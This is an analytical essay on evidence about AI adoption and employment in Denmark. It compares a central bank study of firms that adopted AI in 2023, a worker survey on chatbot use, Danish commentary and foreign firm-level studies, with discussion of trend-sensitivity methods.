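Economists have disagreed about this kind of trend before. In *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, Wolfers (2006) re-examined the effect of American laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. Earlier research had given each state its own trend and found a large effect. Wolfers argued that those trends could absorb part of the response to the laws. He allowed the effect to change over time and found that divorces rose sharply after the laws passed, but that most of the rise disappeared within a decade.

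The Danish study avoids this problem by fitting the trends only to data from before 2023, but the trends then depend entirely on a short period. Lee and Solon (2011), in *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, found that Wolfers's results changed a great deal with the estimation method. They concluded that this type of comparison becomes weaker when effects can vary over time, especially if each unit also has its own trend. Both conditions apply to the Danish study.

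In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2022) note that extending a straight trend is valid if the difference in trends is exactly linear. Since that is rarely certain, they suggest reporting how the result changes as the assumption is relaxed. The table does this for the simplest case, where the adopters' relative trend is too steep by a fixed amount each year.

| Trend too steep by, per year | Gap left in October 2025, all adopters | Gap left, adopters with fewer than 100 FTEs |
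|---|---|---|
| 0 log points | 11% | 15% |
| 1 log point | 9% | 12% |
| 2 log points | 6% | 10% |
| 3 log points | 3% | 7% |
| 4 log points | 1% | 5% |

An error of about 4.2 points a year would remove the average gap, and an error of 5.8 points would remove the gap among small adopters. Mendez, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Parallel Trends in Difference-in-Differences Using honestdid in Stata*, calls the size of error at which a conclusion no longer holds the "breakdown value". The true breakdown values are lower than 4.2 and 5.8 because the estimates are also subject to chance. If the standard error is large, an error of 2 points a year could be enough to make the average gap statistically insignificant.

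Rambachan and Roth propose two kinds of limit on the possible error. The first restricts how much the difference in trends can change from one period to the next, which is useful if growth may be gradually returning to normal. The whole average gap would disappear if the adopters' relative growth fell short of the trend by 2.2 log points in 2023, 4.4 in 2024 and 6.6 a year in 2025. The second kind of limit caps later disturbances at some multiple of the largest earlier one. The moderndid software guide *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis* recommends it for economic shocks that hit the groups differently, such as a rise in interest rates.

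The second limit needs care with the Danish data because the trend lines were fitted to 2021 and 2022, so the flat coefficients for those years would make earlier disturbances look tiny. It would be fairer to fit the lines to 2018 and 2019 and measure how far adopters and comparison firms had drifted apart by 2022. The gap among small adopters would be easy to attribute to trend error if the two groups had drifted apart by six log points a year, but difficult if they had drifted by only one or two, even through a pandemic.

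A firm's hidden plan to limit headcount might not show up in its earlier growth, so it requires a different check. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) breaks the bias from a missing variable into several factors, including how closely the variable is related to treatment and to the change in the outcome. Applying this method to the Danish study would show how strongly such plans must predict both AI adoption and hiring to explain the gap. Firm size and education could serve as benchmarks because they are known to predict adoption.

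## Why has total employment in Denmark not fallen?

Denmark had 3,096,000 employees in September 2026, 27,100 (0.9%) more than a year earlier, according to Danmarks Statistik's *2.900 flere lønmodtagere i september* (2026). According to Bonin and colleagues, weak growth at the 2023 adopters does not show up in such figures because the firms that fell behind employ too few people to noticeably affect the total.

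If, in round numbers, small adopters employ 3% of all workers and their employment ends up 15% below trend, total employment is at most 0.45% lower than it would have been. That is about 14,000 jobs in a country with 3.1 million employees, assuming that nobody these firms failed to hire found other work. The shortfall would have built up over almost three years, at about 5,000 jobs a year. Denmark was recently adding more than five times as many jobs each year.

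The 3% is an assumption and is probably too high. Statistics Denmark counted 2,750 firms using AI in 2023, which would need an average of 34 employees each to make up 3% of the workforce. The 3% would have to come from fewer firms than that, because the 2,750 include large firms, whose employment stayed on trend, and firms that had already used AI in 2022.

However, the calculation leaves out firms that adopted AI later. If small firms that started using AI in 2024 and 2025 employed another 6% of workers and their employment was already 5% below trend, the total shortfall would rise to 0.75%, or 23,000 jobs, which is still less than one year's job growth.

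A shortfall of this size is hard to detect because nobody knows precisely what employment would otherwise have been. The Danish government's *Economic Survey December 2025* (2025) forecast that employment would grow by 13,000 in 2026. It grew by 27,100 over the year to September. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they differ by about 14,000, as much as the whole shortfall in the first calculation.

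### Do industries with many adopters lose jobs?

Bonin and colleagues also looked for an effect at the level of industries. In the June slides, they measured an industry's exposure to AI by how many of its employees worked at the firms that adopted in 2023:

*s*(i) = employment at 2023 adopters in industry i / total employment in industry i

Both numbers are from January 2023. Later figures would have made an industry look less exposed if its adopters had shrunk.

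They then added up the firms' departures from trend to get a departure for each industry, and estimated

*ẽ*(i,t) = α(i) + μ(t) + Σ γ(τ) × *s*(i) × 1[t = τ] + ε(i,t)

Here *ẽ*(i,t) is the industry's departure from trend, α(i) is a constant for the industry and μ(t) is the part that all industries share in month t. The coefficient γ(τ) measures how much further below trend more exposed industries are in month τ. If γ is −0.4, an industry where adopters employ 30% of workers is 8 log points further below trend than one where they employ 10%, because 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.08.

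AI-exposed industries lost employment relative to trend. This could be because adopters fell behind other firms in their industry, or because all firms in exposed industries did badly. In the September paper, Bonin and colleagues separate the two explanations with an exact decomposition, meaning that the parts add up to the whole. They attribute about a quarter of the relationship between exposure and employment to adoption and three quarters to composition, since exposed industries contain more firms that are shrinking whether or not they adopt AI.

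The table works through such a decomposition for two invented industries. Departures from trend are in log points.

| | Advertising | Hotels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of employees at adopters | 30% | 10% | 20 percentage points |
| Comparison firms' departure from trend | −7 | −1 | −6 |
| Adopters' departure from trend | −17 | −11 | −6 |
| Gap between adopters and comparison firms | −10 | −10 | 0 |
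| Whole industry's departure from trend | −10 | −2 | −8 |

An industry's departure from trend equals its comparison firms' departure plus the adopters' share times the gap. This gives −7 + 0.30 × (−10) = −10 for advertising and −1 + 0.10 × (−10) = −2 for hotels, a difference of 8 points. The gap lowers employment by 3 points in advertising and 1 point in hotels, accounting for 2 of the 8 points. The other 6 arise because the comparison firms did worse in advertising than in hotels. Adoption therefore accounts for a quarter of the difference and composition for the rest, as in the Danish results.

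Within each industry, adopters are 10 log points behind non-adopters. Using only the industry totals gives a γ of −0.4, or a gap of 40 log points, which overestimates the effect of adoption fourfold.

The adoption part is also small because large firms have more weight in an industry's employment than in the study's main estimate, and employment at large adopters stayed on trend. An industry dominated by one large AI user counts as highly exposed even if that firm has as many employees as expected.

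AI's share of the industry losses may be less than a quarter if the firms that adopted AI had planned to hire less anyway. But AI may also have contributed to the other three quarters. For example, a translation agency that doesn't use AI can lose customers who now translate their own documents with a chatbot. If the agency then stops hiring, its decline counts as composition, although AI caused it.

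The June slides put more emphasis on AI users. Bonin and colleagues wrote that "always-adopters", presumably firms that reported using AI in every survey round, drove the industry results, while employment at never-adopters grew. The September decomposition is better evidence because it compares adopters with other firms in the same industry before attributing anything to adoption.

Neither version estimates the effect of AI on total employment. The regression compares industries with one another, and μ(t) removes any change common to all of them. If 1,000 people took jobs in hotels instead of advertising, the comparison would show a loss in advertising, the more exposed industry, but total employment would be unchanged. In June, Bonin and colleagues were still working on a macroeconomic model to study the total.

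### Exposed jobs were weakening before ChatGPT

American data show that exposed industries could be in trouble for reasons other than AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that workers in 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming unemployment benefits. The risk had long been lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. It began to rise in the exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was launched, and levelled off after the launch.

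Interest rates could explain much of this. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, and as rates rose, the difference in risk between exposed and less exposed occupations narrowed. Frank and colleagues first ran a regression without interest rates and found a large and highly significant deterioration in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's launch. The remaining post-launch effect was no longer significant when they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently. Frank and colleagues also mention the end of the technology sector's pandemic hiring boom and a tax change that made software development more expensive, but they do not try to determine which cause mattered most.

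Unemployment records miss many new graduates, who may not qualify for benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to start in the most exposed jobs, and for the classes of 2021 and 2022 the difference began before ChatGPT was released. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely to start in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the job market for graduates was weak overall, not only in work that AI can do.

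These results fit the composition part of the Danish decomposition well. If higher interest rates hurt Danish consultancies and software firms, or if these firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, employment would have fallen below trend at both adopters and comparison firms in those industries.

Interest rates are less useful for explaining the gap between AI adopters and their rivals in the same industry. Frank and colleagues argue against dating AI's effects from the launch of ChatGPT and say that settling the matter requires data linking workers to the firms that adopted AI. The Danish study has such data. The American deterioration levelled off after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the Danish gap kept widening, and widened faster in 2025. Interest rates could still explain part of the gap if they hit adopters harder than their rivals.

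### Did the people who were not hired find other jobs?

In June, Bonin and colleagues suggested that AI was spreading slowly enough, compared with normal job turnover, that "workers are simply employed elsewhere". The central bank drew a similar conclusion in September because it found no effect on total employment.

Total employment is weak evidence that the people whom AI-adopting firms would otherwise have hired found work elsewhere. If none of them had, employment would have been perhaps half a per cent lower, which is too little to notice.

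Normal turnover is a better argument. If a quarter of Danish employees left their jobs each year and employers replaced them, there would be about 775,000 hires a year, or 2.1 million over 33 months. In the earlier example of a firm with 50 FTEs, six missing jobs meant eight fewer hires. At the same ratio, 14,000 missing jobs would mean about 19,000 fewer hires, less than 1% of the total. Most people who missed out on one of these jobs could probably have found another.

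Employers were also looking for workers. In B.T.'s *Det danske arbejdsmarked trodser usikkerhed i den globale økonomi* (2026), Erik Bjørsted, chief economist of the trade union Dansk Metal, says that vacancies on Jobnet, a Danish job portal, were at their highest since late 2022 and that some firms were searching for staff in vain. Wholesale and retail trade and transport together added 2,200 employees in September, but a job in a shop or warehouse is a poor substitute for the analyst job a graduate wanted. The public sector, which the AI survey does not cover, provided 11,300 of the 27,100 additional jobs over the year.

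The growth also may not have benefited the people adopters would have hired. Foreign workers and older people account for part of it, according to B.T.'s *Beskæftigelsen er vokset med næsten 30.000 på et år* (2026). In Børsen's *Nyt arbejdsmarked driver dansk økonomi* (2026), Kristian Skriver of the business organisation Dansk Erhverv writes that employment among Danes under 65 fell by 9,800 full-time workers in a year, while the economy grew by 6.2%.

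That fall does not necessarily mean that work had become harder to find. The number of working-age Danes is set to decline over the next ten years, and a smaller population has fewer workers even if the same proportion of people have jobs. Employment rates account for population size, and Bonin and colleagues saw no clear break between the rates for young people and others in either the registers or the national labour force survey.

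The employment rate for all young people can stay the same while employment falls in particular jobs. *AI og effekten på jobs kompetencekrav og løn*, a research brief from Aarhus University that puts a study of German workers in a Danish context, reports no fall in the number of jobs since ChatGPT's release. However, it reports a significant fall in employment among young people in highly exposed occupations and a rise among people over 50 in exposed occupations. If this holds for Denmark, some young people probably found a different kind of job from the one they would otherwise have had.

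To find out what happened to the people firms would otherwise have hired, researchers would have to follow people instead of jobs. Nobody can identify those applicants, but the registers should show which education programmes used to send many graduates to the small firms that adopted AI in 2023. Researchers could then compare later graduates of those programmes with graduates of programmes that sent few. They would need to measure how long the graduates took to find a first job, what it paid, how many hours they worked and whether the job matched their education.

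The effect would be hard to detect. If 10% of a programme's graduates used to start at such firms, and those firms cut hiring by a fifth, only 2% of each graduating class would have to look elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates for workers' earnings and hours are precise enough, ruling out effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, but they cover people already in work and so miss those who were never hired.

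Studies also need to follow recent graduates for as long as earlier ones. In Frank and colleagues' full sample, graduates from 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates. But when the economists counted only jobs that started within 12 months for every class, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had found work faster than their classmates.

### Why this may not last

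The calculation uses 3% of workers because few firms had adopted AI by 2023. The share of firms using AI has since risen from 15% to 59%, so many more people now work at firms that could reduce hiring. The table shows the possible effect on a workforce of 3.1 million, again assuming that nobody finds another job.

| Share of workers at firms that fall behind | Shortfall at those firms | Effect on total employment | Missing jobs |
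|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | −0.45% | 14,000 |
| 15% | 15% | −2.25% | 70,000 |
| 15% | 25% | −3.75% | 116,000 |

A loss of 70,000 jobs would equal more than two and a half years of growth at the recent pace and would be hard to miss. People would also find it harder to get other work, because there would be fewer firms without AI to hire those the adopters turned away.

AI has also become far more capable since 2023. Frank and colleagues report that the length of the tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024, which is roughly a sixteenfold increase per year. The chatbots of 2023 mostly responded to one request at a time, while newer systems can do long pieces of work on their own. A firm that could use AI only to draft emails in 2023 may now be able to give it much of a junior employee's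 work.

But firms that adopted later may not see the same 15% shortfall. Part of it may have nothing to do with AI, and large firms, which employ many of the workers now at AI-using firms, showed no shortfall. Competition may also push prices down more when most firms use AI. If all the accounting offices in a town become cheaper to run, they may have to lower their prices, and their clients may then buy more. A single early adopter is under less pressure to lower its prices.

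Improvements in AI may not lead employers to cut hiring. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers had underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. After seeing evidence of what it could do, they revised their beliefs but not their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training instead.

According to ynet, the central bank expects no material effect on total employment until at least the end of 2028, but considers "pockets of unemployment" possible. A slowdown before then would not necessarily be due to AI. In December 2025 the government already expected employment growth to fall to 7,000 in 2027, partly because some companies might have to adjust their staff after years of weak productivity.

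## Why do other Danish analyses find no job losses?

In March 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard reported that encouraging staff to use AI chatbots had made no measurable difference to employment at Danish workplaces. Dansk Industri, the employers' confederation, and Arbejderbevægelsens Erhvervsråd, the labour movement's think tank, have also been more optimistic than the central bank. The analyses differ in whom they studied and when, which could explain most of the disagreement about how many people firms employ. Their findings on whether using AI causes firms to hire less are harder to reconcile.

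### A survey of workers in 11 occupations

Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, which can reach every Dane through a digital mailbox. They invited 115,000 workers to answer a survey in late 2023 and the same number in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The main results use the 2024 responses, which came from about 7,000 workplaces.

All respondents worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots can save time on at least one task: software development, IT support, marketing, HR, customer support, accounting, financial advice, law, journalism, teaching and clerical work. Only about one in five of those invited answered, so people interested in AI could be overrepresented. The economists randomly varied the reward for taking part and found that people's willingness to answer made little difference to the results.

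About 43% of workers in the survey said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed them to, and 6% said it had banned them. Chatbot use was much higher where employers took an active role.

| What the employer does | Workers who have used chatbots at work | Workers who use them daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encourages use | 76% | 18% |
| Encourages use, provides a chatbot and offers training | 93% | 28% |

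Humlum and Vestergaard linked the responses to the same wage register that the central bank used, with data up to December 2024. They then compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged use with those that did not, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In simplified form, their monthly equation is

*Y*(i,t) = α(i) + *X*(i,t) + Σ β(τ) × *A*(i) × 1[t = τ] + ε(i,t)

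Here i is a worker or a workplace, and α(i) removes lasting differences in level between workers or between workplaces. *X*(i,t) allows changes over time to differ by occupation and, for workers, also by age, gender and experience. *A*(i) is 1 for a chatbot user or a workplace that encourages chatbot use, and 0 otherwise. β(τ) measures how much the difference between the two groups has changed since November 2022.

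They also estimated one average effect for 2023 and one for 2024, with an added term, λ × *A*(i) × t, that lets adopters follow a different straight-line trend from everyone else.

### No measurable change in pay or employment

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the differences did not grow afterwards. The yearly estimates rule out an average effect on earnings above 2%, and the monthly ones rule out an effect above 3%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version, had ruled out effects above 1%.

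The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect either, although the estimates for individual occupations are imprecise.

Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not differ measurably from others in total hours, share of early-career workers, or numbers of jobs created and cut. People who had worked there before ChatGPT's release did not lose hours, whether they stayed or moved to another employer. This agrees with the central bank's finding that firms adjusted through hiring rather than dismissals.

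Some of these results are less precise than they look. The estimates for job creation and destruction rule out changes above 0.5% of employment a month, but a gap that reaches 6% after two years grows by only 0.25% a month. These estimates could therefore miss the drop in hiring that Bonin and colleagues found.

The same is probably true of young workers. The estimates rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career workers, which is about 8% in these occupations. In the earlier example of a 50-person firm that cut its hiring of young and older people equally, the share of young employees was about 6% below the firm's trend after almost three years. For a share of 8%, that is a fall of about half a percentage point. After two years the fall would be about a quarter of a point, which the estimates don't rule out. Only the result for total hours clearly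 conflicts with the central bank's, because it rules out changes above 2%.

Humlum and Vestergaard did find that early-career employment had fallen in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark. The share of early-career workers dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. They calculated how much of this drop could come from workplaces that encouraged AI use, which made up 43% of the total. If all of these workplaces had seen the largest fall the estimates allow, 0.33 percentage points, the overall share would have dropped by 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points, less than a quarter of the actual decline. This fits the central bank's industry results, in which adoption explained only about a quarter of the relationship between AI exposure and falling employment.

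### New tasks and new occupations

Work did change in other ways. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots even where the employer did nothing, compared with about 17% where the employer was active. Of the new AI-related tasks, 42% involved producing content, 35% checking AI output or compliance, and 26% fitting chatbots into the workplace, for example by writing rules for their use. Chatbots also created work for people who did not use them. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new AI-related work, mostly dealing with pupils' use of AI.

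Among AI users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. This may be why time savings had not led to fewer jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers had reorganised work instead of using less labour.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, their hours in their current occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job relative to those of non-users. The change was clearest among people who had moved into IT support and, to some extent, office work, where newcomers can often choose their own tools and need no licence. Teachers and accountants, who need several years of education, showed no such change.

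Earnings of chatbot users who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change jobs to earn more, whether or not they use chatbots, so the 12 points do not measure the effect of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that about 3 points came from moving into better-paid occupations. They also note that chatbots may have helped people switch, or people who had just switched may have found chatbots especially useful.

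### The two studies side by side

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Unit | Worker or workplace | Firm |
| Coverage | 11 exposed occupations, in the public and private sectors | Private firms outside finance and farming, with at least ten employees |
| Adoption | Workers say in late 2024 that they use chatbots or that their employer encourages them | The firm first reports using any type of AI in 2023 |
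| Comparison | Workers or workplaces without use or encouragement | Firms in the same industry that report no AI use |
| Main outcomes | Earnings, hours, early-career share, job creation and destruction | FTEs, recent hires, separations, wages |
| Earlier trends | None in the monthly estimates; one shared trend for adopters in the yearly ones | A separate trend for each firm, fitted to 2021–2022 |
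| People never hired | Missing from the worker results, but reflected in workplace hours | Reflected in the firm's FTEs |
| Employment after two years | No change above 2% | 6% below trend |

Both studies take employment from the same register, so the outcome data are unlikely to explain the difference. The last two rows also show that people who were never hired don't fully explain it, because a workplace's total hours fall when it leaves a post empty, no matter who would have got the job.

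### Differences that could reconcile them

Nearly half of the central bank's 11% gap opened after Humlum and Vestergaard's data ended, so that part does not contradict their results. The comparison is between the remaining 6% and their estimate of at most 2%.

The two studies also cover different adopters. The AI survey behind the central bank's study leaves out the public sector, where most teachers work, and banks and insurance companies, where most financial advisers work. The central bank found a gap only at firms with fewer than 100 FTEs, whereas the main results of the chatbot study are not split by size. If small firms accounted for about three quarters of the central bank's average after two years, as they seem to have done later, the gap at those firms was then about 8%. An average that gave them a quarter of the weight would show a gap of only about 2%. A workplace with 20 employees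 may also be a branch of a large company, where the central bank's results suggest there would be no gap.

Timing also matters, because the chatbot survey did not record when a workplace began to encourage the use of ChatGPT. Many employers still restricted it in 2023, so some of the workplaces that encouraged it had probably started only months before the survey. If a third of the workplaces that encouraged it had started early and were 6% behind, while the rest had not changed, the average gap would again be 2%.

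The sampling method may also have hidden some losses. Humlum and Vestergaard drew their 2024 sample from people who held jobs in the 11 occupations in June 2024. If a small firm's only marketing employee left in 2023 and the owner used a chatbot instead of hiring a replacement, nobody at that firm could answer as a marketing professional. Such cases would hide a fall in employment if they were more common at firms that encouraged chatbots.

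The yearly estimates may also understate an effect that builds up gradually, because the trend line for adopters is fitted to the whole period, including the months after ChatGPT. Suppose there were two years of earlier data, the trends did not differ before ChatGPT, and a gap then grew steadily to 6% by December 2024. The gap would average 4.7% over 2024, but the yearly estimate would be only about 3%, because the rest would be counted as part of the trend. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that this happened with occupational switching, where the estimate was 4% in the monthly results but 1.3% in the yearly ones.

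Even 3% is more than the study allows, though, and its monthly estimates simply compare growth since November 2022, with no trend line that could hide a gap. The central bank's method can show a gap where this comparison shows none if adopters used to grow faster than their rivals and then slowed to the same pace.

In the chatbot study, the choice of method probably matters less. Workplaces with different policies had followed similar paths before ChatGPT, so extending their earlier trends would not have produced much difference between them. Encouragement also had little to do with the type of firm. Observable characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, and firm size was unrelated to it. By contrast, the central bank's 2023 adopters were larger than other firms and employed more people in exposed occupations, so they are more likely to have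 been on a different path even without AI.

The chatbot comparison also has a weakness, because the survey did not record which workplaces encouraged chatbot use until two years after ChatGPT launched. Workplaces that had grown quickly and were short of staff by 2024 had a good reason to encourage it. If many did so for that reason, their growth could have hidden job losses at other workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

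### The disagreement about cause

These differences could bring the central bank's 6% down to 2% or less, especially together. They explain less well why more intensive use made no difference. If using AI leads firms to hire less, employment should fall most at workplaces that encourage chatbots, provide them and train people to use them. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on employment at those workplaces either. The adoption data that Bonin and colleagues describe show only whether a firm uses AI, so they don't allow the same check.

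The small amount of time saved suggests why. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard reported average time savings of 3%. Encouragement raises the share of users from 41% to 76%. If each user saves 3% and employers turn all of it into fewer hours, that increase would lower employment in the exposed occupations by about 1%. With a company chatbot and training as well, the fall would be about 1.6%. The study could hardly have detected a fall of either size.

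So finding no effect doesn't show that chatbots save no labour. But savings this small cannot explain why the 2023 adopters were 6% below trend after two years, let alone why the small firms among them were 15% below by late 2025. Time saved by chatbots is therefore less likely to have caused most of the gap that had opened by the end of 2024.

Kinds of AI other than chatbots might have had a larger effect. In 2023, Danish firms reported using AI to automate workflows or for machine learning more often than to produce text, and the chatbot survey covers neither of those uses. Owners may also have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this as a possible reason for the decline in early-career jobs, but they mean hiring freezes unrelated to whether a firm has adopted AI. Such freezes could explain the central bank's gap only if they were more common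 at firms that had adopted AI.

The chatbot study provides little evidence about 2025, when the gap widened faster and AI systems became much better at longer tasks. Time savings measured in 2024 are a poor guide to what firms could save a year later.

### How the central bank presented its findings

The central bank published its own analysis on the same day as the working paper. It is titled *Kunstig intelligens og arbejdsmarkedet: Omstillingen er begyndt* ("Artificial intelligence and the labour market: The transition has begun") and was written by Saman Darougheh, Asbjørn Klein, Andreas Kuchler and Morten Spange. The bank introduced it by saying that total employment had not yet changed markedly, but that firms that adopted generative AI early showed signs of a transition.

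The working paper measured more than "generative AI", since it also included technologies such as machine learning and image recognition. Unless the companion analysis followed a different group, some of its early adopters may not have used generative AI.

"The transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark," Governor Signe Krogstrup said, according to Xinhua. In the press release, which B.T. quoted, she left open whether employment would fall or rise in the long run, and said that Denmark's flexible labour market and widespread digitalisation put it in a good position to benefit.

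These statements are compatible with the chatbot study, which also found changes in work but not in total hours. The press release went further, saying that nobody in Denmark or abroad had previously been able to identify such patterns at firm level in the same way. But Humlum and Vestergaard had already linked employers' chatbot policies to the wage register at thousands of Danish workplaces. The central bank's advantage was that it could date a firm's first use of AI and follow the firm for another year.

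### Dansk Industri and the labour movement's think tank

Dansk Industri reached the opposite conclusion from the central bank, according to Johannesson's (2026) analysis *Tager AI dit job?*, published in the newspaper Jyllands-Posten on the day the working paper came out. Its introduction says that AI leads to job losses according to the central bank, but creates more jobs according to Dansk Industri. This overstates the central bank's position, since Krogstrup, as Myllerup reported, declined to call the slowdown a sign that AI was taking jobs.

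Both conclusions could be based on correct figures. Suppose employment at firms with AI used to grow by 5% a year and now grows by 3%, while employment at other firms has grown by 2% all along. Firms with AI are still adding jobs faster than the rest, which an employers' organisation could present as evidence that AI creates jobs. But they also employ fewer people than they would have if they had kept growing at 5%, and the central bank measured that difference.

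Dansk Industri took a similar view in August. Hartung (2026), in *AI kan koste dig jobbet*, quotes Andreas Holbæk Espersen, a director there, as saying its members had generally not begun to cut posts. He expected AI to lead to more jobs eventually. His observation about job cuts fits the central bank's results, because a firm that leaves vacancies unfilled has not cut posts in the usual sense.

Espersen was responding to a survey by the consultancy Ballisager, in which almost half of Danish firms expected AI to cost jobs within two years. The consultancy's director, Morten Ballisager, called the extent worryingly high and pointed to layoffs announced by the bank Nordea and the IT company Netcompany. Both are large companies, whereas the central bank found its gap at small ones. Hartung's article also says in its introduction that AI has so far led to more jobs, but its evidence is that total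 employment has risen, which could have happened for many other reasons.

According to Hartung, the think tank Arbejderbevægelsens Erhvervsråd concluded that AI seems to supplement employees more than it replaces them and may create new tasks. The point about new tasks agrees with the chatbot study. But AI that supplements workers can still reduce hiring, as in the accounting office example.

The think tank also estimated, in an earlier analysis from 2024, that AI could complement 89% of jobs in finance and insurance, according to *Financial sector most exposed* (2024), an article from the finance workers' union Finansforbundet. That figure describes what AI could do in those jobs and does not measure whether employers later hired more or fewer people.

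The think tank's optimism also depends on further training. In B.T.'s *Ekspert er optimistisk trods frygt for AI på arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), its senior analyst Frederik Olsen says that Denmark must invest in such training if employees are to keep benefiting from AI. The same article reports a survey in which far more Danes expected AI to benefit companies than expected it to benefit employees. Training mainly helps people who already have a job, while the central bank's results suggest that AI has so far most affected people whom small firms did not hire.

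## What do studies in other countries find?

The results of foreign studies of firms that use AI vary as much as those of the Danish analyses. Some economists found fewer jobs at such firms, some found more, and some found no difference. Findings on occupations are more consistent. Employment among young people in AI-exposed jobs has weakened in the United States, and perhaps in Australia, while total employment has held up.

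### Firms that adopt AI

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026). They combined survey answers about AI with company accounts, and assigned each European firm the AI adoption rate of comparable American firms. An Italian furniture maker's staffing plans can't influence how many American furniture makers use AI, so the American rate reflects how useful AI is to such firms. The economists then estimated how productivity and staffing differed at European firms whose American counterparts used AI more.

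Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI adoption raised output per worker by 4%, with no loss of jobs and with higher wages. With the same number of workers, a firm would then be producing about 4% more, so new business used up all the labour that AI saved. They attribute the gain to more capital per worker, and found it mainly in medium and large firms. However, their method could miss jobs that AI replaced. If demand for software grew on both sides of the Atlantic, software firms in both places would adopt AI and hire staff at the same time, and the extra demand could hide the job losses.

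In the United States, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms. They used online CVs from 62 million workers at 285,000 firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,599 firms had done by March 2025. The relative decline in junior employment began in early 2023 and reached about 9% after six quarters. It came from slower hiring, and a drop in the number of juniors leaving made up for only part of it. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015.

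Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared junior with senior employment inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects all staff equally, and still found that junior employment fell by about 10% relative to senior employment. The drop could still reflect a plan to hold down headcount, because a general hiring freeze shrinks the junior group fastest. Junior jobs with little exposure to AI showed no significant change, which is better evidence that AI played a role. At the Danish adopters, however, less exposed jobs also fell behind.

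Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to classify managers' statements from 340,361 earnings calls, the conference calls in which listed companies discuss their results with investors. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had described actual AI use in two consecutive quarters, and matched 1,296 adopters with similar firms in the same sector that had never met that criterion. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched firms. Over three years that adds up to roughly 2%, far less than the 11% in the Danish study. Across the whole study period, the effect was largest in the middle third of adopters by assets, and large adopters showed no significant change. Even the smallest third are listed companies, so few of them can resemble a Danish firm with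 30 employees.

One American study does include many firms of that size, and it found the opposite of the Danish result. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked payment records to online career profiles for 21,559 firms. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, including payments to AI vendors. The third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the workforce data. Ramp's business depends on what companies spend, so it has a commercial interest in good news about AI.

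A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The comparison firms adopted later and then spent similar amounts per employee. The top third of adopters by spending, at about $34 per employee a month, had on average 10% more staff over the first two years than expected from the comparison firms. Their entry-level employment was 12% higher. The other adopters spent about $3 per employee a month and showed no significant change.

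AI is unlikely to explain all of that growth. The estimated gain reaches 32% after 18 months and 57% after two years, although the two-year figure is based on fewer firms. Spending of $34 a month per employee seems too small to produce gains that large. A start-up that has just raised money may buy software and hire people at the same time. About a third of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. The heavy spenders also differed significantly from their comparison firms in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption.

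AI adoption is linked to almost no change in the number of jobs that firms advertise. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, the Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) examined about a million American firms from September 2023 to November 2025. They measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier advertisements that listed AI or machine-learning skills, and tested whether the firm then advertised fewer jobs. Most of their estimates would mean that AI raised the number of advertisements by 0.04–0.13% if read as cause and effect, but they advise against that reading. They also compared 72 industries with different rates of AI use and again found no sign of a decline.

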